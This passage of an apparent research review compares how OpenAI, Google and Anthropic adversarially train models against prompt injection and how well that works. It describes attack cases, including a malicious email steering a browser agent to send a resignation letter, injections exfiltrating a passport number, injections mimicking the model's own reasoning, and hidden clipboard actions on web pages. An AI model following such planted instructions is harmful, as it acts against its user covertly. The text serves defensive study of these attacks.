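OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker sends a draft prompt injection to a simulator, receives the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft. In an example from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email gets the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained the agent on attacks that still worked against it, and by December 2025 all Atlas users had the new version. The company calls this retraining continuous but doesn't give a schedule, attack success rates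 before or after retraining, or results from attacking the new version.

OpenAI has published much more about a later attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it against several defender models while those models learned to resist it. This took about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. The finished attacker then wrote injections used to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues say its predecessors had supplied attacks for every production model since GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), gives GPT-5.3 as the first.

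Wallace and colleagues also tested whether a better inner search produces a more robust model. They trained a smaller GPT-5 model against each of three attackers: one that was fixed, one that was fixed but could query the model and revise its attacks, and one that kept learning during training. Training against the third gave the best resistance to direct injections in held-out tests. The learning attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against a single defender.

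Less is public about Anthropic's training attacks. Wallace and colleagues cite the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) as an example of adversarial training by reinforcement learning. They say the attacks used in such training usually come from human testers, prompted language models and real attempts against deployed systems.

The detailed accounts from Google and OpenAI all describe attackers that write real text. These attackers avoid the main weakness of relaxed attacks, but the accounts provide no evidence on whether CAT or LAT would work for a deployed model.

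### Success rates before and after training

In Google's tests, attack success depended heavily on whether the attacker adapted to the model. Shi and colleagues first tried 1,799 prompts with injections optimized against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then ran three of their attacks directly on Gemini 2.5. The table gives the share of test conversations in which each attack's best injection made the model send the user's passport number to the attacker.

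| Tool the attack exploited | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in the training data) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in the training data) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Training nearly eliminated successful injections with random tokens, even for the calendar, where it had little effect on TAP's fluent injections. In academic experiments, models trained with CAT similarly resisted odd strings better than rewritten requests. Google trained on text, so a gap between vectors and text can't explain the Gemini result. Shi and colleagues also used the same attack algorithms in training and testing, so unfamiliar algorithms can't explain it either. They acknowledge that they can't say how much the training protects against other attacks.

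Even an attack adapted to a defence can miss injections that would work better. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences, such as warnings and filters, on Gemini 2.0. In 8 of 24 comparisons, injections optimized against the undefended model worked better on the defended model than injections optimized against the defended model itself. The adapted attack could have used the same text, so it had failed to find the better injections. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defences gave the search a poor signal.

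OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 bear on whether a trainer needs the worst inputs. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's injections by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all coding-agent tasks from training. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Training on weaker attacks can therefore protect against stronger ones, at least when the same attacker writes both. Many attacks still succeeded, though grading errors account for some of these cases.

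The largest gain was against injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, so that it treats the attacker's instructions as its own plan. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this kind of attack, so the weakness was already known when OpenAI trained GPT-5.6.

Wallace and colleagues also let GPT-Red query GPT-5.6 and revise its injections, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-Red had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so an attacker trained further against GPT-5.6 might do better.

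OpenAI continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of indirect injections resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. These figures are averages over all of GPT-Red's queries. An attack that fails 99 times and works on the hundredth try therefore counts as a 1% success rate, although a real attacker would have succeeded.

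OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI credits new training techniques, which it does not specify. Comparisons on fixed prompts can exaggerate progress, and OpenAI notes that it chose the ones in its system card because they were designed to break earlier models. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI also tested Astra against other attackers left out of training, which could adapt over several turns of conversation, and found that Astra resisted them better than earlier models did.

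### What outsiders found

In a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that some attempts succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had used adversarial training in developing Gemini 2.5, but the competition didn't include a version of the model without it, so the results don't show whether the training helped.

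For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts. Successes should have become rarer if participants had been close to exhausting the working injections, so the competition ended long before that point.

People also missed many attacks that work. OpenAI built a copy of the competition, had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in it, and reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues held, however, people did better than the automated search. OpenAI's comparison may understate what people can do, since Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human result when it wrote a single injection without querying the target.

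The competition's attacks later became a benchmark, so readers can compare OpenAI's internal results with an outside test of the same models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the internal figures for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, as reproduced by TechFeed, gives the outside results.

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect injections, success per attempt | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
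|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. Luna did best against GPT-Red and worst on the benchmark, where its failure rate was more than twice Sol's. GPT-5.6 Sol also barely improved on GPT-5.5's 20.8% failure rate on the benchmark, although Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 improved on earlier models in all their tests. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, helped develop the benchmark, and the models may have run under different settings. Still, the reversed order suggests that success against GPT-Red is a poor guide to how these models compare against other attackers.

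OpenAI reports that Astra did improve on an outside test, a larger set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, which is about a threefold drop, compared with 18-fold in the internal test. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds can't exceed 15 times the average chance for a single attempt, so the 8.5% implies an average of at least 0.57% per attempt, almost three times the 0.21% that GPT-Red achieved. The attacks date from competitions in early 2026, well before Astra's release, so an attacker who adapted them to Astra would probably succeed more often.

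Sometimes outsiders find failures without a competition. Fortune (2025) reported that social media users posted working injections soon after OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, including one that hid "copy to clipboard" actions in a page's buttons. OpenAI had started hardening the agent long before the launch. These attacks came before the December update, so they don't show how well the retrained agent would have resisted them.

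### Attempts, other safeguards and missing reports

The success rate of attacks on a single model can vary greatly with the number of tries the attacker gets. In the competition, people succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for the same model on a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that the model is much harder to attack in some situations than in others, which an average per attempt doesn't show.

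Later Claude models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 3%. Anthropic also uses attacks that adapt to the model. Digital Applied (2026) reports that such attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, had a success rate of 0.41% against one of Anthropic's June 2026 models, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

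These before-and-after figures don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because each new model also differs from the last in size, data and other training, and some tests include additional safeguards. OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra, for example, comes from a version with safeguards enabled. In a controlled test, developers would train two copies of the same model, one with the automated attacks and one without, and give both to the same outside attackers. Neither Google nor OpenAI reports such a test for a deployed model.

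Developers also differ in what they publish. In a comparison from early 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave prompt injection success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, which ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on where the model encountered the injection. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google gave only relative improvements for Gemini 3.

The outside tests have limits as well. The developers helped sponsor and design Gray Swan's competition, and the organizers later gave each developer the successful attacks on its models. Developers may therefore have trained later models on attacks much like those in the benchmark. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, whereas OpenAI's own tests used high reasoning settings. Dziemian and colleagues gave each attacker only one injection in one turn, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has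 had less training on multi-turn attacks, images and jailbreaks. Neither source therefore provides much evidence about attackers who work through a long conversation.

Real attacks may go unrecorded, because a criminal who finds a working injection has reason to keep it secret and the victim may never notice. Most scenarios in the competition counted an attack as successful only if the model's reply gave the user no sign of it, and participants still succeeded 8,648 times.
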